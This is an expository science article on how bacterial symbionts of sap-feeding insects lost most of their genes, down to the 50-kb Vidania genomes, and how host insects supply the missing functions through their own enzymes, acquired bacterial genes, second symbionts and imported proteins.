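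Even so, ten or more lineages would probably not have lost so many of the same kinds of genes unless their way of life had much the same effect on each. Of the 114 protein-coding genes that all 21 genomes still contain, about three quarters help to copy DNA or turn its instructions into proteins, and a fifth help to make amino acids. The genomes differ in which other genes they have kept, including some in those same categories. Moran and Mira had expected such differences, because chance deletions early in a symbiosis would remove different neighbouring genes in each lineage.

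## What the genomes lost and what they kept (from 2000)

Moran and Mira could work out which genes *Buchnera* had lost because its complete genome had just become available. Shigenobu, Watanabe and colleagues sequenced the *Buchnera* of the pea aphid in *Genome sequence of the endocellular bacterial symbiont of aphids Buchnera sp. APS* (2000). The genome consists of one chromosome of 640,681 DNA letters and two small plasmids.

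Researchers infer a gene's function from its sequence by finding a similar gene in a bacterium they can grow and study, and assuming that the two do the same job. This works well for *Buchnera*, because all but a handful of its genes have a recognisable counterpart in *E. coli*. If *E. coli* uses five genes to make a substance, *Buchnera* can probably make it too if it has all five, and almost certainly cannot if it has none. Cases in which only some of the genes are present are harder to judge, and they became more common as researchers turned to smaller genomes.

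### What *Buchnera* can no longer do

*E. coli* lives in a gut where the food supply keeps changing, and its regulator genes switch other genes on and off in response. *Buchnera* lacks most of these regulators, so it probably has little control over how much of each protein it makes. It also lacks genes that free-living bacteria use to defend themselves, along with many DNA repair genes.

Other losses affect the outer layers of the cell. Bacteria related to *E. coli* have two membranes made largely of fatty molecules called phospholipids. The outer membrane also carries lipopolysaccharides, large molecules of fat and sugar that shield the cell from its surroundings. *Buchnera* lacks the genes to make phospholipids or lipopolysaccharides. It still has membranes, so the aphid presumably provides material for them.

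*Buchnera* has kept the genes for making essential amino acids and lost those for making non-essential ones, which the aphid can make itself. Competition between aphids explains this pattern, because only the loss of an essential amino acid would have left an aphid with fewer offspring. The bacterium's own needs do not explain it, since it needs both kinds for its proteins.

The *Buchnera* of the cedar aphid (*Cinara cedri*) has lost much more. Its genome is 422 kb long and has 362 protein-coding genes, according to Tamames, Gil and colleagues (2007) in *The frontier between cell and organelle*. It can no longer make tryptophan or the vitamin riboflavin, and a second bacterium in the same aphid may have taken over making them. But it still has complete sets of genes for copying its DNA and making proteins, and a simple metabolism that releases energy, all of which even a heavily reduced symbiont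 seemed to need.

### *Carsonella*: 160 kilobases

Biologists had reasons to expect a lower limit on genome size. They had damaged bacterial genes at random and identified about 300 that bacteria could not grow without, according to Scientific American's *Tiny Genome May Reflect Organelle in the Making*. The lowest estimates of the smallest genome that could support a cell were about 400 kb.

Nakabachi, Yamashita and colleagues (2006), in *The 160-kilobase genome of the bacterial endosymbiont Carsonella*, then reported that the genome of *Carsonella ruddii* is 159,662 letters long. This bacterium is the inherited symbiont of the psyllid *Pachypsylla venusta*. Psyllids are small sap-feeding relatives of aphids, and this one lives in swellings on the leaf stalks of hackberry trees.

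The genome had at most 182 genes, many of them shorter than their counterparts in other bacteria. Genes took up 97 per cent of the DNA, and most overlapped with a neighbour, so that the last bases of one gene were also the first bases of the next. The average overlap was about ten bases. G and C made up only 16.5 per cent of the genome's bases, the lowest share then known in any bacterium.

Nakabachi and colleagues found many genes for building proteins and making amino acids, but many that biologists considered essential for life were missing. Nancy Moran, a team member, told Chemistry World that the genome had "gone beyond what seems possible for life". The team suggested that the insect cell might make up for the missing functions.

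*Carsonella*'s small genome does not reduce the total amount of DNA it maintains, however. Nakabachi and Moran (2022), in *Extreme Polyploidy of Carsonella, an Organelle-Like Bacterium with a Drastically Reduced Genome*, measured about 60,000 copies of the genome in a single insect bacteriocyte. Together, these copies contain nearly 10 billion DNA letters, as many as about 2,000 *E. coli* genomes. Some of the bacteria must contain thousands of copies, perhaps tens of thousands. This much DNA is further evidence against the idea that these bacteria lost genes because copying DNA required too many resources.

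### The gaps that Tamames and colleagues found

Tamames and colleagues suspected that the published list of *Carsonella* genes included some that no longer worked. A computer search may match a shortened gene to a working one even if the shortened gene has lost a part it needs to function. They checked whether each gene still coded for the sections and individual amino acids that its protein was known to need. They also searched for overlooked genes, including in places where related bacteria have a gene, and compared the results with an earlier proposal for the smallest set of genes a living cell needs.

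A cell must copy its DNA to divide. An enzyme called helicase separates the two strands, and another, primase, lays down short starting pieces from which DNA polymerase builds the new strands. One of the new strands forms in fragments, which a ligase joins. Gyrase relieves the twisting that builds up ahead of the moving machinery. In *Carsonella*, Tamames and colleagues found badly damaged genes for helicase and primase and none for ligase or gyrase. Only two core parts of the large DNA polymerase complex remained.

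To make a protein, a cell first copies the gene into RNA. *Carsonella* had the core of the enzyme that does this. The enzyme also needs a part called a sigma factor to recognise where genes begin, but the gene for that part had lost half of its functional sections.

The cell then builds the protein on a ribosome, a structure made of RNA and about 50 proteins. Small molecules called transfer RNAs carry amino acids to the ribosome, and enzymes called aminoacyl-tRNA synthetases attach the right amino acid to each transfer RNA. *Carsonella* had 28 transfer RNA genes, enough to read every three-letter sequence that codes for an amino acid, but the genes for at least nine synthetases were missing or damaged. Tamames and colleagues also counted 15 of 50 essential ribosomal proteins as missing or damaged. Their detailed list names only 12, possibly because they found the other three when they searched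 for overlooked genes.

*Carsonella* also seemed to have become less useful to the insect. It lacked the pathways for making histidine, phenylalanine and tryptophan. The threonine pathway was complete except for one gene, *thrB*, which probably no longer worked. Tamames and colleagues concluded that *Carsonella* could not meet the psyllid's needs. They proposed that another symbiont, still undetected in this species, was supplying the rest and might eventually replace *Carsonella*.

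They also argued that *Carsonella* no longer qualified as a mutualistic symbiont, or even as a living organism, and was something between a cell and an organelle. Whether that description is right depends partly on what counts as an organism, but the gaps in its gene set are harder to dispute. *Carsonella* does copy its DNA and divide, so if its own genes are not enough for this, something in the insect must help.

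Individual gaps are less certain, because the evidence comes entirely from DNA sequences. Nobody had tested whether the shortened proteins worked, and 29 genes still had no known function. The symbiont of the deep-sea clam *Calyptogena magnifica* also lacks *thrB* in an otherwise complete threonine pathway, although the rest of its metabolism appears complete. An unidentified enzyme may therefore carry out the missing step in both bacteria.

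### *Carsonella* in other psyllids

The *Carsonella* genomes of other psyllids look much more stable than those of a bacterium on its way to extinction, which should have a different set of broken genes in each host and eventually lose most of them. Riley, Kim and Hansen (2017), in *Genome Sequence of "Candidatus Carsonella ruddii" Strain BC*, found 173,802 letters and 198 protein-coding genes in the *Carsonella* of the tomato psyllid. ("Candidatus" marks the name of a bacterium that nobody has grown in pure culture.) *Comparative Genomics Underlines Multiple Roles of Profftella, an Obligate Symbiont of Psyllids* describes another *Carsonella* genome, with 173,853 letters and 202 protein-coding genes. Its genes are in the same order as those of a related strain, and both strains have every gene with a known function.

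*Highly Reduced Complementary Genomes of Dual Bacterial Symbionts in the Mulberry Psyllid* gives a range of 158 to 174 kb for *Carsonella* genomes from several psyllid lineages, so the first one sequenced was also one of the smallest. Biologists have found *Carsonella* in every psyllid species they have examined.

Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Time-resolved comparative genomics of 'Candidatus Carsonella ruddii' across psyllid lineages*, added seven complete genomes from four psyllid families. The genomes ranged from 165.7 to 174.0 kb and had 195 to 213 protein-coding genes, of which all seven shared 155. Only 40 other genes occurred in some of the genomes but not in others. About 27 per cent of the shared genes help build proteins, 19 per cent handle amino acids, and Wu and colleagues could not assign a function to another quarter.

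The main *Carsonella* lineages began to separate an estimated 50 to 68 million years ago, based on a tree calibrated with insect fossils. Since then, the genes' DNA sequences have changed a great deal, and are less than 80 per cent identical between the most distant pairs of genomes. If the 155 shared genes had been useless, deletions would have removed many of them over such a long time. Most of them must still do something that the bacterium or the insect needs, even if the proteins look too short or altered to work.

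All seven genomes still have genes for making histidine, so the loss of that pathway in *Pachypsylla* is not typical of *Carsonella*. Four of the seven lack several of the genes needed to make tryptophan. Losing the ability to make an amino acid is not always a sign that the partnership is failing, because another bacterium or the insect itself can supply some of the missing steps. Wu and colleagues did not test what supplies them in their seven species. They found no second symbiont in any of the 20 insects they screened from *Cacopsylla chinensis*, one of the four species whose *Carsonella* lacks tryptophan genes.

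### What happens below 200 kilobases

The gaps in *Carsonella*'s protein-building machinery turned out to be typical of bacteria with such small genomes. In *How do bacterial endosymbionts work with so few genes?* (2024), McCutcheon, Garber and colleagues compared genes across a wide selection of bacteria with genomes under 1,000 kb. Below about 400 kb, endosymbionts almost always lack the genes to build their own cell envelope and to control what passes through it. These genes tend to disappear together, probably because a cell that cannot build a membrane also has trouble placing transport proteins in it.

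Genes for copying DNA and making proteins last longer. Above about 200 kb, most endosymbionts still have enough transfer RNAs and synthetases to translate their own genes, and nearly all the ribosomal proteins. Below that size, all of these begin to disappear. One symbiont of cicadas has no transfer RNA genes for eight of the amino acids its genes encode. McCutcheon and colleagues call 200 kb a tipping point. The boundary is approximate and comes from comparing different lineages rather than watching one of them shrink. But symbionts from five major groups of bacteria fall below it, and because those groups last shared an ancestor more than 3 billion years ago, the symbionts must have reached this condition independently.

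The remaining proteins have also changed, often partly because the genome has an excess of A and T, as in *Buchnera*. McCutcheon and colleagues compared the amino acid content of proteins from almost 100,000 bacteria and other single-celled microbes. Symbionts with tiny genomes had some of the most unusual amino acid contents, more unusual than those of most microbes from very hot or acidic places. In *Zinderia*, a symbiont with a genome just over 200 kb, lysine, isoleucine and asparagine make up 18, 17 and 13 per cent of the proteins, compared with bacterial averages of 5, 6 and 4 per cent.

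Such proteins probably fold less reliably. Many endosymbionts make large amounts of GroEL, a protein that helps other proteins fold, and this may partly compensate. A list of their genes therefore somewhat overstates what these bacteria can do, since a gene may still work but less well than it once did.

### Two bacteria that divide the work

Leafhoppers and planthoppers, two other groups of sap-feeding insects, have symbionts with even smaller genomes. Many depend on two bacteria at once. One is usually *Sulcia*, a member of the Bacteroidota, and the other belongs to the Betaproteobacteria.

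In many leafhoppers, the second bacterium is *Nasuia*. In 2013, Gordon Bennett and Nancy Moran reported a *Nasuia* genome of 112 kb with 137 protein-coding genes, then the smallest known in any bacterium. *Complete Genome Sequences of the Obligate Symbionts "Candidatus Sulcia muelleri" and "Ca. Nasuia deltocephalinicola"* gives a range of 112 to 245 kb for the genomes of *Sulcia* and its betaproteobacterial partners, which together supply all ten essential amino acids. Later, *Stable nutritional endosymbiosis across cryptic diversity of a leafhopper species complex* reported *Nasuia* genomes of about 106 kb from leafhoppers of the genus *Verdanus*. In these insects, *Sulcia* has a genome of about 191 kb and makes eight of the ten essential amino acids, while *Nasuia* makes the other two.

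Because the two bacteria divide the labour, each can safely lose what the other provides, but losing its own share would harm the insect. Neither genome alone therefore shows how much the insect receives. Both bacteria had their genes in the same order as their counterparts in other leafhoppers, so even *Nasuia* had changed little for a long time after its early losses.

### The smallest genomes in planthoppers

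In most planthoppers, *Sulcia* lives alongside a bacterium called *Vidania*. Until 2026, the smallest *Vidania* genome described was about 109 kb. *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses* (Michalik, Franco and colleagues, 2026) reported two that were less than half that size.

Researchers sequenced DNA from 149 planthopper species in 19 families, collected around the world between 2004 and 2021. The samples came from abdomens or dissected bacteriomes and contained DNA from the insect and all its microbes, which they separated by computer. *Vidania* was present in 87 species from 15 families, and *Sulcia* usually accompanied it. They report assembling 131 complete genomes, but their separate counts, 63 for *Sulcia* and 67 for *Vidania*, add up to 130.

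The family trees of both bacteria matched that of the insects, so Michalik and colleagues could work out which genes the bacteria had in the last common ancestor of living planthoppers, which began to diversify about 263 million years ago. If a gene survives in both of the oldest branches, for instance, the ancestor must have had it. The ancestral *Vidania* had at least 169 genes with known functions, including 43 for making seven essential amino acids: methionine, arginine, threonine, tryptophan, phenylalanine, lysine and histidine. The ancestral *Sulcia* had at least 164, with pathways for the other three, leucine, isoleucine and valine.

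*Sulcia* makes eight essential amino acids in leafhoppers but only three in planthoppers, although both groups inherited it from a common ancestor. The pathways a symbiont keeps evidently depend on what its partner symbiont can make, as well as on what the insect needs.

Michalik and colleagues found no sign that either bacterium had gained a gene in that time. *Sulcia* changed relatively little. Its genomes range from 137.7 to 180.4 kb, and it kept all its ancestral genes for making amino acids, except that most strains lost the gene for one step in phenylalanine synthesis. *Vidania* genomes vary much more, from 136.6 kb down to 50.1 kb, and each amino acid pathway has disappeared from at least one of them. Even so, all but one of the *Vidania* genomes kept the ancestral gene order.

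Most losses were gradual, and some genomes still have more than 95 per cent of the ancestral genes. But five *Vidania* lineages each lost 25 to 49 genes on a single branch of the tree. In four of the five, the insects had also lost *Sulcia*. Some of these insects have unusual ways of life. The young of two families feed on fungi, for example, and one species lives in caves. Changes in diet or the arrival of other microbes may have made many of *Vidania*'s genes unnecessary, but the study could not establish which change came first.

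### The same small genome, twice

The smallest genome, from an unnamed species of the planthopper genus *Saccharosydne*, has 50,141 DNA letters and 68 protein-coding genes with identified functions. The second smallest, from *Malenia bosnica*, has 52,460 letters and 62 such genes. Both are about a third the size of the ancestral genome and about 1/90 the size of an *E. coli* genome.

Some genomes of *Hodgkinia*, a symbiont of cicadas, have fewer genes than the small *Vidania* genomes. In those cicadas, however, the original bacterium has split into several lineages that each carry part of the old gene set and apparently share the gene products. Each small *Vidania* genome is the complete genome of its lineage.

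An incomplete assembly could make a genome look smaller than it is, so Michalik and colleagues confirmed that the ends of the assembled sequences overlapped to form a circle, and mapped the original DNA fragments back onto them. The number of genes is less certain than the size. These genes have changed so much that standard software often misses them, so the researchers used a custom search based on known *Sulcia* and *Vidania* genes. They usually counted a gene as working if it had at least 60 per cent of the expected length. Across all the *Vidania* genomes, they also found 86 possible genes that resembled nothing in the databases, and left them out of the comparisons. They may therefore have missed a few working genes and counted some that no longer work.

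The two insects belong to superfamilies that separated about 263 million years ago. Relatives of each still have *Vidania* with larger genomes, which contain genes that both tiny genomes lack. Since the bacteria do not seem to gain genes, the two lineages must have lost these genes separately, yet they kept almost the same set.

If each lineage had kept about 65 of the 169 ancestral genes at random, they would have only about 25 in common. The losses were clearly not random. Part of the resemblance arises because any bacterium that still makes proteins needs a ribosome. Both genomes have genes for ribosomal RNA and for 35 to 38 ribosomal proteins. They also have six to eight genes for parts of the enzymes that copy DNA and RNA, and 15 others that help maintain the genome or make proteins from it. Only one or two genes have other roles in metabolism.

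Neither genome has any genes for aminoacyl-tRNA synthetases, which the bacteria still need to make proteins. *E. coli* uses more than 30 genes to copy its DNA, and *Vidania* genomes have only two to eight of them. The missing proteins probably come from the insect. Michalik and colleagues did not observe this directly, but it is hard to see how *Vidania* could otherwise copy or read its genome.

### Why both kept phenylalanine

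Both bacteria kept the full ancestral set of *Vidania* genes for making phenylalanine and lost the pathways for the other six amino acids their ancestor could make. This match is only modest evidence of a common cause, because two lineages that each kept one of the seven pathways at random would keep the same one about one time in seven. The rest of the family tree makes chance a much less likely explanation. *Vidania* has kept the phenylalanine pathway more consistently than any other across all the planthoppers, and only one of the 67 genomes lacks it.

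Michalik and colleagues think the reason is the insect's cuticle, the outer layer that is both skin and skeleton. Insects convert phenylalanine into another amino acid, tyrosine, and use it to make compounds that harden and darken the cuticle. A hard cuticle protects them from enemies and from drying out. Even if a planthopper got most of its amino acids from a richer diet or another microbe, it might still need a dependable source of phenylalanine to build a new cuticle whenever it moults. Studies of beetles and of the group that includes ants and bees have also found that the main contribution of some symbionts is to help build the cuticle.

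The exception fits this explanation. *Meenoplus skotinophilus* lives in caves, where a planthopper may not need a hard, dark cuticle. Its *Vidania*, with a genome of 84.8 kb, has lost the phenylalanine pathway but kept the one for lysine, another component of cuticle. Michalik and colleagues suspect that cave life explains the loss, but they proposed this after the genome was sequenced, and the evidence comes from a single species.

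Other bacteria complicate the argument. The *Saccharosydne* sample contained *Tokpelaia* and the *Malenia* sample contained *Sphingomonas*, both of which have largely complete sets of genes for making amino acids. They may explain how *Vidania* could lose six pathways, but if they can also make phenylalanine, it is unclear why *Vidania* still has to. They might make too little, live in the wrong part of the insect, or have arrived too recently for *Vidania*'s pathway to decay. Testing the cuticle hypothesis would require removing *Vidania* or blocking its phenylalanine pathway and seeing whether the insect's next cuticle was soft or pale, which the study did not do.

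### Why a larger synthetic cell can grow alone

The smallest genome of any cell that can grow by itself in the laboratory is artificial. It has 531 kb, about ten times as much DNA as the smallest *Vidania* genome. A team at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States published it in 2016. They started with *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats and already has a small genome, and disabled genes to find out which ones the cell needed. They then designed a shorter chromosome with those genes, built it chemically and transferred it into a cell of a related species. The resulting cell, called JCVI-syn3.0, has 473 genes, including 149 whose function the team did not know.

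The table compares the synthetic cell with *E. coli* and the symbionts. Most of the counts are for protein-coding genes, but the synthetic cell's count includes 35 RNA genes. The *Vidania* counts include only genes with an identified function.

| Bacterium | Genome size (kb) | Genes | Nutrients supplied to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | about 4,600 | about 4,300 | Not dependent on a host; makes all 20 amino acids for itself |
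| *Buchnera*, pea aphid | 641 | about 590 | Essential amino acids, riboflavin |
| JCVI-syn3.0, synthetic cell | 531 | 473 | No host; takes its amino acids from the medium |
| *Buchnera*, cedar aphid | 422 | 362 | Most essential amino acids, but not tryptophan |
| *Carsonella*, seven psyllids | 166–174 | 195–213 | Essential amino acids; some strains lack tryptophan genes |
| *Carsonella*, *Pachypsylla* | 160 | 182 | Some essential amino acids; no pathways for histidine, phenylalanine or tryptophan |
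| *Sulcia*, planthoppers | 138–180 | at least 164 in their ancestor | Leucine, isoleucine, valine |
| *Nasuia*, leafhopper | 112 | 137 | Two essential amino acids |
| *Vidania*, *Malenia* | 52 | 62 | Phenylalanine |
| *Vidania*, *Saccharosydne* | 50 | 68 | Phenylalanine |

Genome size alone does not determine whether a cell can live independently. The pea aphid's *Buchnera* has more DNA and more genes than the synthetic cell, yet nobody has grown it outside an aphid. The difference lies in which genes each has kept. Many of *Buchnera*'s genes are for making amino acids, some of which go to the aphid. The synthetic cell has almost no genes for this because its medium already contains amino acids.

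The synthetic cell's designers kept the genes it needs to use that rich medium, which supplies small molecules such as sugars, amino acids, vitamins and the building blocks of DNA. Nearly a fifth of its genes help build the cell membrane or work in it, for instance by bringing in nutrients. The cell also has its own enzymes for copying DNA and a full set of synthetases and ribosomal proteins, so it can turn the molecules it takes in into more cells.

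The same medium would not help *Vidania* or *Carsonella*. McCutcheon and colleagues found no genes in symbionts with genomes under 200 kb for making any part of the envelope or the proteins that move molecules across it. Most amino acids cross a bare membrane far too slowly to feed a growing cell. These bacteria also need finished proteins, such as the missing synthetases, which an ordinary medium does not contain and which are much too large to cross a membrane without special machinery. An insect cell would have to deliver these proteins, supply material for the membranes and carry nutrients across them.

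For the smallest genomes, the missing genes are much stronger evidence of dependence than failed attempts to grow the bacteria in culture. A better culture medium could supply nutrients the bacteria can no longer make, but it could not restore the ability to build a membrane or make the enzymes that read DNA.

### A floor of three genes

Michalik and colleagues suggest that the two smallest *Vidania* genomes may be close to the lower size limit in planthoppers, since two lineages independently ended up with nearly the same genes. About 55 of these genes keep the bacterium itself working, and the rest are for making phenylalanine.

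Mitochondria show that the limit can be much lower if the host supplies more. The most reduced mitochondrial genomes known have only four genes, two for ribosomal RNA and two for proteins. These mitochondria import all their other proteins from the host cell.

Michalik and colleagues derive a theoretical minimum of three genes from this comparison. Two would code for the ribosomal RNAs, which every known bacterial, mitochondrial and chloroplast genome has kept, and the third for a protein useful to the host. The symbiont would need the ribosomal RNAs to make the protein, and the host would gain nothing from maintaining a genome that lacked the protein's gene. A lineage could reach this minimum only if its host supplied everything else, including all the ribosomal proteins. No known symbiont is close to it, and the smallest *Vidania* genomes still have more than 20 times as many genes.

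## How insects supply and control their bacteria (from 2010)

The smallest symbiont genomes lack genes that every cell needs, so something in the insect has to make up for them. To find out what, researchers needed the insect's genome as well as the bacterium's. The pea aphid's genome became available in 2010. According to *Aphids evolved novel secreted proteins for symbiosis with bacterial endosymbiont*, the genome has 34,604 predicted genes, more than any other insect genome sequenced at the time, and a fifth of them resemble no gene in any other organism.

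Unlike most mitochondrial genes, *Buchnera*'s missing genes did not move to the chromosomes of their host, the aphid. Sloan, Nakabachi and colleagues (2014) note in *Parallel Histories of Horizontal Gene Transfer Facilitated Extreme Reduction of Endosymbiont Genomes* that the aphid genome contains only two small fragments of *Buchnera* DNA, and that neither works. To replace the missing functions, an insect can use genes it already had, genes it has acquired from other bacteria, or a second symbiont.

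### An amino acid made in two cells

Three of the ten essential amino acids, leucine, isoleucine and valine, are called branched-chain amino acids because their carbon atoms form a fork. Bacteria make all three with largely the same enzymes. In the pea aphid, making valine takes four steps.

| Step | Reaction | Gene | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two molecules of pyruvate join to form acetolactate | *ilvI* and *ilvH* | *Buchnera* |
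| 2 | Acetolactate becomes dihydroxyisovalerate | *ilvC* | *Buchnera* |
| 3 | Dihydroxyisovalerate loses water and becomes 2-oxoisovalerate | *ilvD* | *Buchnera* |
| 4 | 2-oxoisovalerate receives an amino group and becomes valine | The aphid's *BCAT*, in place of the bacterial *ilvE* | Aphid cell |

Cells produce pyruvate when they break down sugar. The first three steps of valine synthesis turn pyruvate into valine's carbon skeleton. The fourth adds the amino group, which contains valine's nitrogen and comes from glutamate, a non-essential amino acid.

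Isoleucine is made in the same four steps, except that a slightly larger molecule, 2-oxobutanoate, replaces one of the two pyruvates. For leucine, *Buchnera* takes the 2-oxoisovalerate from step 3 and lengthens it by one carbon atom, using enzymes from four more genes. The amino group is again added last.

*Buchnera* lacks *ilvE*, the bacterial gene for that last step. *A substrate ambiguous enzyme facilitates genome reduction in an intracellular symbiont* recounts that Shigenobu and colleagues reported its absence in 2000 and suggested that another *Buchnera* enzyme carried out the step. The aphid genome encodes a different candidate, BCAT, an enzyme that moves amino groups between glutamate and the branched-chain amino acids. Animals mostly use BCAT to break these amino acids down, but the reaction is reversible. An aphid cannot build the carbon skeletons, but if *Buchnera* provides them,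 it can add the amino groups.

The presence of the gene showed only that this was possible. *Aphid genome expression reveals host–symbiont cooperation in the production of amino acids* (Hansen and Moran, 2011) compared gene activity in bacteriocytes with activity in other aphid tissues. The aphid genes that could fill gaps in *Buchnera*'s pathways, including the one for BCAT, were more active in the bacteriocytes. Biochemical experiments in 2013 confirmed BCAT's role in making leucine. BCAT probably completes isoleucine and valine too, since the last reaction is nearly the same.

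If aphid bacteriocytes produce extra BCAT to compensate for their symbiont's loss of *ilvE*, psyllid bacteriocytes should not need to, because the psyllid symbiont, *Carsonella*, still has the gene. Sloan and colleagues found that BCAT was indeed about as active in the bacteriocytes of the psyllid *Pachypsylla venusta* as in the rest of its body. Mealybugs, whose symbionts have lost *ilvE*, produce extra BCAT in their bacteriocytes, as aphids do.

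*Buchnera* also needs leucine, isoleucine and valine to build its own proteins. If it really has no enzyme for the last step, it must get the finished amino acids back from the aphid. *A Genomic Reappraisal of Symbiotic Function in the Aphid/Buchnera Symbiosis* suggests that shared last steps of this kind make *Buchnera* less likely to take nutrients without giving any in return. A bacterium that kept the carbon skeletons could not turn them into protein.

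The aphid also has to keep providing glutamate. Insects can make it by attaching ammonia, a waste product, to other molecules. In *Pachypsylla*, a gene for this process was 31 times as active in the bacteriocytes as in the rest of the body. Another gene, for an enzyme that releases ammonia from the asparagine in plant sap, was 327 times as active. These results show that bacteriocytes are well equipped for recycling, but they do not overturn Douglas's earlier conclusion that recycled waste matters little to an aphid's nutrition, because gene activity does not measure how much nitrogen passes through these reactions.

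### The insect's own genes

Bacteriocytes in different sap-feeding insects rely on many of the same enzymes. *Metabolic Coevolution in the Bacterial Symbiosis of Whiteflies and Related Plant Sap-Feeding Insects* compared aphids, mealybugs, psyllids and whiteflies. Each has a different main symbiont, but none of these symbionts has the gene for the enzyme that adds the amino group in the last step of making phenylalanine. In all four insects, the bacteriocytes produce large amounts of a corresponding animal enzyme. They also produce an enzyme that makes ornithine, a starting material for arginine.

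The four symbionts lost their genes independently, so the similarity probably reflects which host enzymes were available to replace them. Animals have only a few enzymes that can carry out steps in making essential amino acids. A symbiont can lose the genes for these steps without depriving its host of those amino acids, as long as the insect makes enough of its own enzyme in the right cells.

Sometimes the bacterium can make up for a loss itself. The *ilvC* enzyme, which carries out step 2 in the table, seems to accept a second starting material and so replace a missing enzyme in making pantothenate (vitamin B5). Such double roles are hard to recognise from a genome alone.

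*Buchnera* needs 2-oxobutanoate to make isoleucine but has lost the gene for the enzyme that produces it, and where it gets the compound remains uncertain. An aphid enzyme that breaks down cystathionine, a sulphur-containing molecule, may supply it. Biologists first suspected a different aphid enzyme, which does the same job as the lost one, but its gene is no more active in bacteriocytes than elsewhere in the body. Psyllids have another candidate enzyme, which aphids and mealybugs lack, and its gene is more than 100 times as active in psyllid bacteriocytes as in the rest of the body.

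The cystathionine enzyme may also help *Buchnera* make methionine. According to the original proposal, aphid cells turn cysteine into cystathionine and then into homocysteine, from which *Buchnera* makes methionine. Experiments confirmed the second conversion but found no evidence of the first. In psyllids, nobody knows where the cystathionine would come from.

*Carsonella* cannot make histidine or tryptophan in *Pachypsylla*, and Tamames and colleagues had suggested that an undiscovered second symbiont supplies them. However, earlier screening had found no second symbiont, and Sloan and colleagues found no replacement genes in the insect. They concluded that the psyllid probably gets enough of both amino acids from its food. This is plausible because the psyllid lives in a gall, a growth of plant tissue that may be more nutritious than ordinary sap, but they did not measure what it eats.

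### Genes acquired from other bacteria

Aphids have acquired several genes from bacteria other than *Buchnera*, but none seems to be involved in *Buchnera*'s core metabolism. Acquired genes matter much more in the citrus mealybug (*Planococcus citri*), a sap-feeding pest. Husnik, Nikoh and colleagues (2013), in *Horizontal gene transfer from diverse bacteria to an insect genome*, found that the mealybug's genome contains at least 22 active genes from several kinds of bacteria. Many of them match functions that the mealybug's symbionts have lost.

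The 22 genes came from relatives of bacteria that often infect insects, such as *Wolbachia* and *Rickettsia*. None came from *Tremblaya*, the main symbiont, even though its genome is only 139 kb long. By contrast, the ancestors of animals and plants acquired many genes from the bacteria that became mitochondria.

Sloan and colleagues then looked for acquired genes in *Pachypsylla*. They separated bacteriomes from the rest of the body in young insects and compared gene activity in three samples of each. Psyllids had also acquired genes from several groups of bacteria, and at least one gene seems to have come from *Carsonella*. Although psyllids and mealybugs had acquired their genes separately, the genes affected very similar pathways.

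Bacterial DNA probably enters insect chromosomes more or less at random, and most of it soon decays, so similar genes are unlikely to have survived in both groups unless they were useful. Their usefulness does not show whether an acquired gene replaced one that the symbiont had already lost, or made the symbiont's copy unnecessary and so allowed its loss. In the second case, the insect would from then on have had to supply something that its symbiont could once make for itself.

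### A second symbiont, sometimes inside the first

A second bacterium can also supply missing functions. In the psyllid *Ctenarytaina eucalypti*, *Carsonella* has lost genes for making arginine and tryptophan, but another symbiont still has them. *Division of labor within psyllids* describes an ancient second symbiont in several species of *Cacopsylla*, also with genes that complement *Carsonella*'s. In *Cacopsylla chinensis*, however, Wu and colleagues found no second symbiont, although tryptophan genes were missing, so even close relatives may differ in how they make up for lost genes.

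The citrus mealybug's second symbiont, *Moranella*, lives inside the cells of *Tremblaya*, which live inside the insect's bacteriocytes. In mealybugs with nested symbionts, genes for making the amino acid phenylalanine are distributed among *Tremblaya*, the bacterium inside it and the insect, according to Michalik, Franco and colleagues (2024) in *Facultatively intrabacterial localization of a planthopper endosymbiont as an adaptation to its vertical transmission*.

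*Tremblaya* can manage without an inner bacterium if it has enough genes of its own. *Molecular evidence for ongoing complementarity and horizontal gene transfer in endosymbiotic systems of mealybugs* (López-Madrigal, Beltrà and colleagues, 2014) reports that a single *Tremblaya* species makes the essential amino acids in the mealybug *Phenacoccus avenae*. Husnik and colleagues also sequenced a *Tremblaya* with no bacteria inside it, and concluded from the comparison that the extreme gene loss in the citrus mealybug's *Tremblaya* probably resulted from the arrival of its inner bacterium, *Moranella*. *Repeated replacement of an intrabacterial symbiont in the tripartite nested mealybug symbiosis* (2016) found that mealybugs have replaced the inner bacterium several times.

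A planthopper from Bulgaria, *Trypetimorpha occidentalis*, may show an early stage of something similar. Along with *Sulcia* and *Vidania*, it carries a more recently acquired bacterium with a genome of about 1,966 kb. In every female that Michalik and colleagues examined, some *Sulcia* cells had enclosed this newer bacterium, but in males the two were always separate. The newer bacterium appeared to enter the eggs only inside *Sulcia*. Its genome contains complete pathways for seven essential amino acids. *Sulcia* and *Vidania* have lost more genes than their relatives in other planthoppers, possibly because the newer bacterium made those genes unnecessary.

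### Getting a protein into a bacterium

Small molecules such as amino acids can pass between cells through transport proteins in their membranes. Moving a whole protein from the insect into a symbiont is harder, and biologists have often treated it as a major step in the symbiont's evolution into an organelle. Mitochondria have elaborate machinery that recognises proteins made elsewhere in the cell and pulls them in.

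In 2014, Nakabachi and colleagues reported the first evidence that a protein made by aphids enters their inherited bacterium, *Buchnera*. The aphid acquired the gene for this protein, RlpA4, from another bacterium and uses it in its bacteriocytes, the cells that house *Buchnera*. The team used antibodies that attach to RlpA4 and found the protein inside *Buchnera* cells. *Buchnera* has no gene for RlpA4, so the protein must have come from the aphid. The experiment did not show what RlpA4 does there or how it gets in.

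The mealybug gave researchers a better chance to test whether imported proteins do anything. Some of its acquired genes are for making peptidoglycan, a bacterial cell wall material that animals do not have. According to Quanta Magazine's *Cell-Bacteria Mergers Offer Clues to How Organelles Evolved* (2019), this discovery suggested in 2013, but did not prove, that *Moranella* might depend on proteins from the insect.

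Bublitz and colleagues supplied much of the missing proof in 2019. They detected a peptidoglycan wall in the mealybug's bacteriocytes, but only around *Moranella*. Neither the insect nor *Moranella* has all the genes needed to build the wall, so the insect's acquired genes and *Moranella*'s remaining genes work together. The team also found one of the insect-made enzymes inside *Moranella*, which it could reach only by crossing the membranes around *Tremblaya* and then *Moranella*'s own envelope.

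This is stronger evidence of cooperation than two complementary lists of genes, because Bublitz and colleagues observed the finished wall. The insect might also be able to control *Moranella* through the wall, since a bacterium with a weakened wall may burst. One hypothesis is that *Tremblaya* obtains missing proteins when *Moranella* cells burst inside it. If so, the insect could influence both bacteria by changing how much wall material it helps to make, but nobody has demonstrated this.

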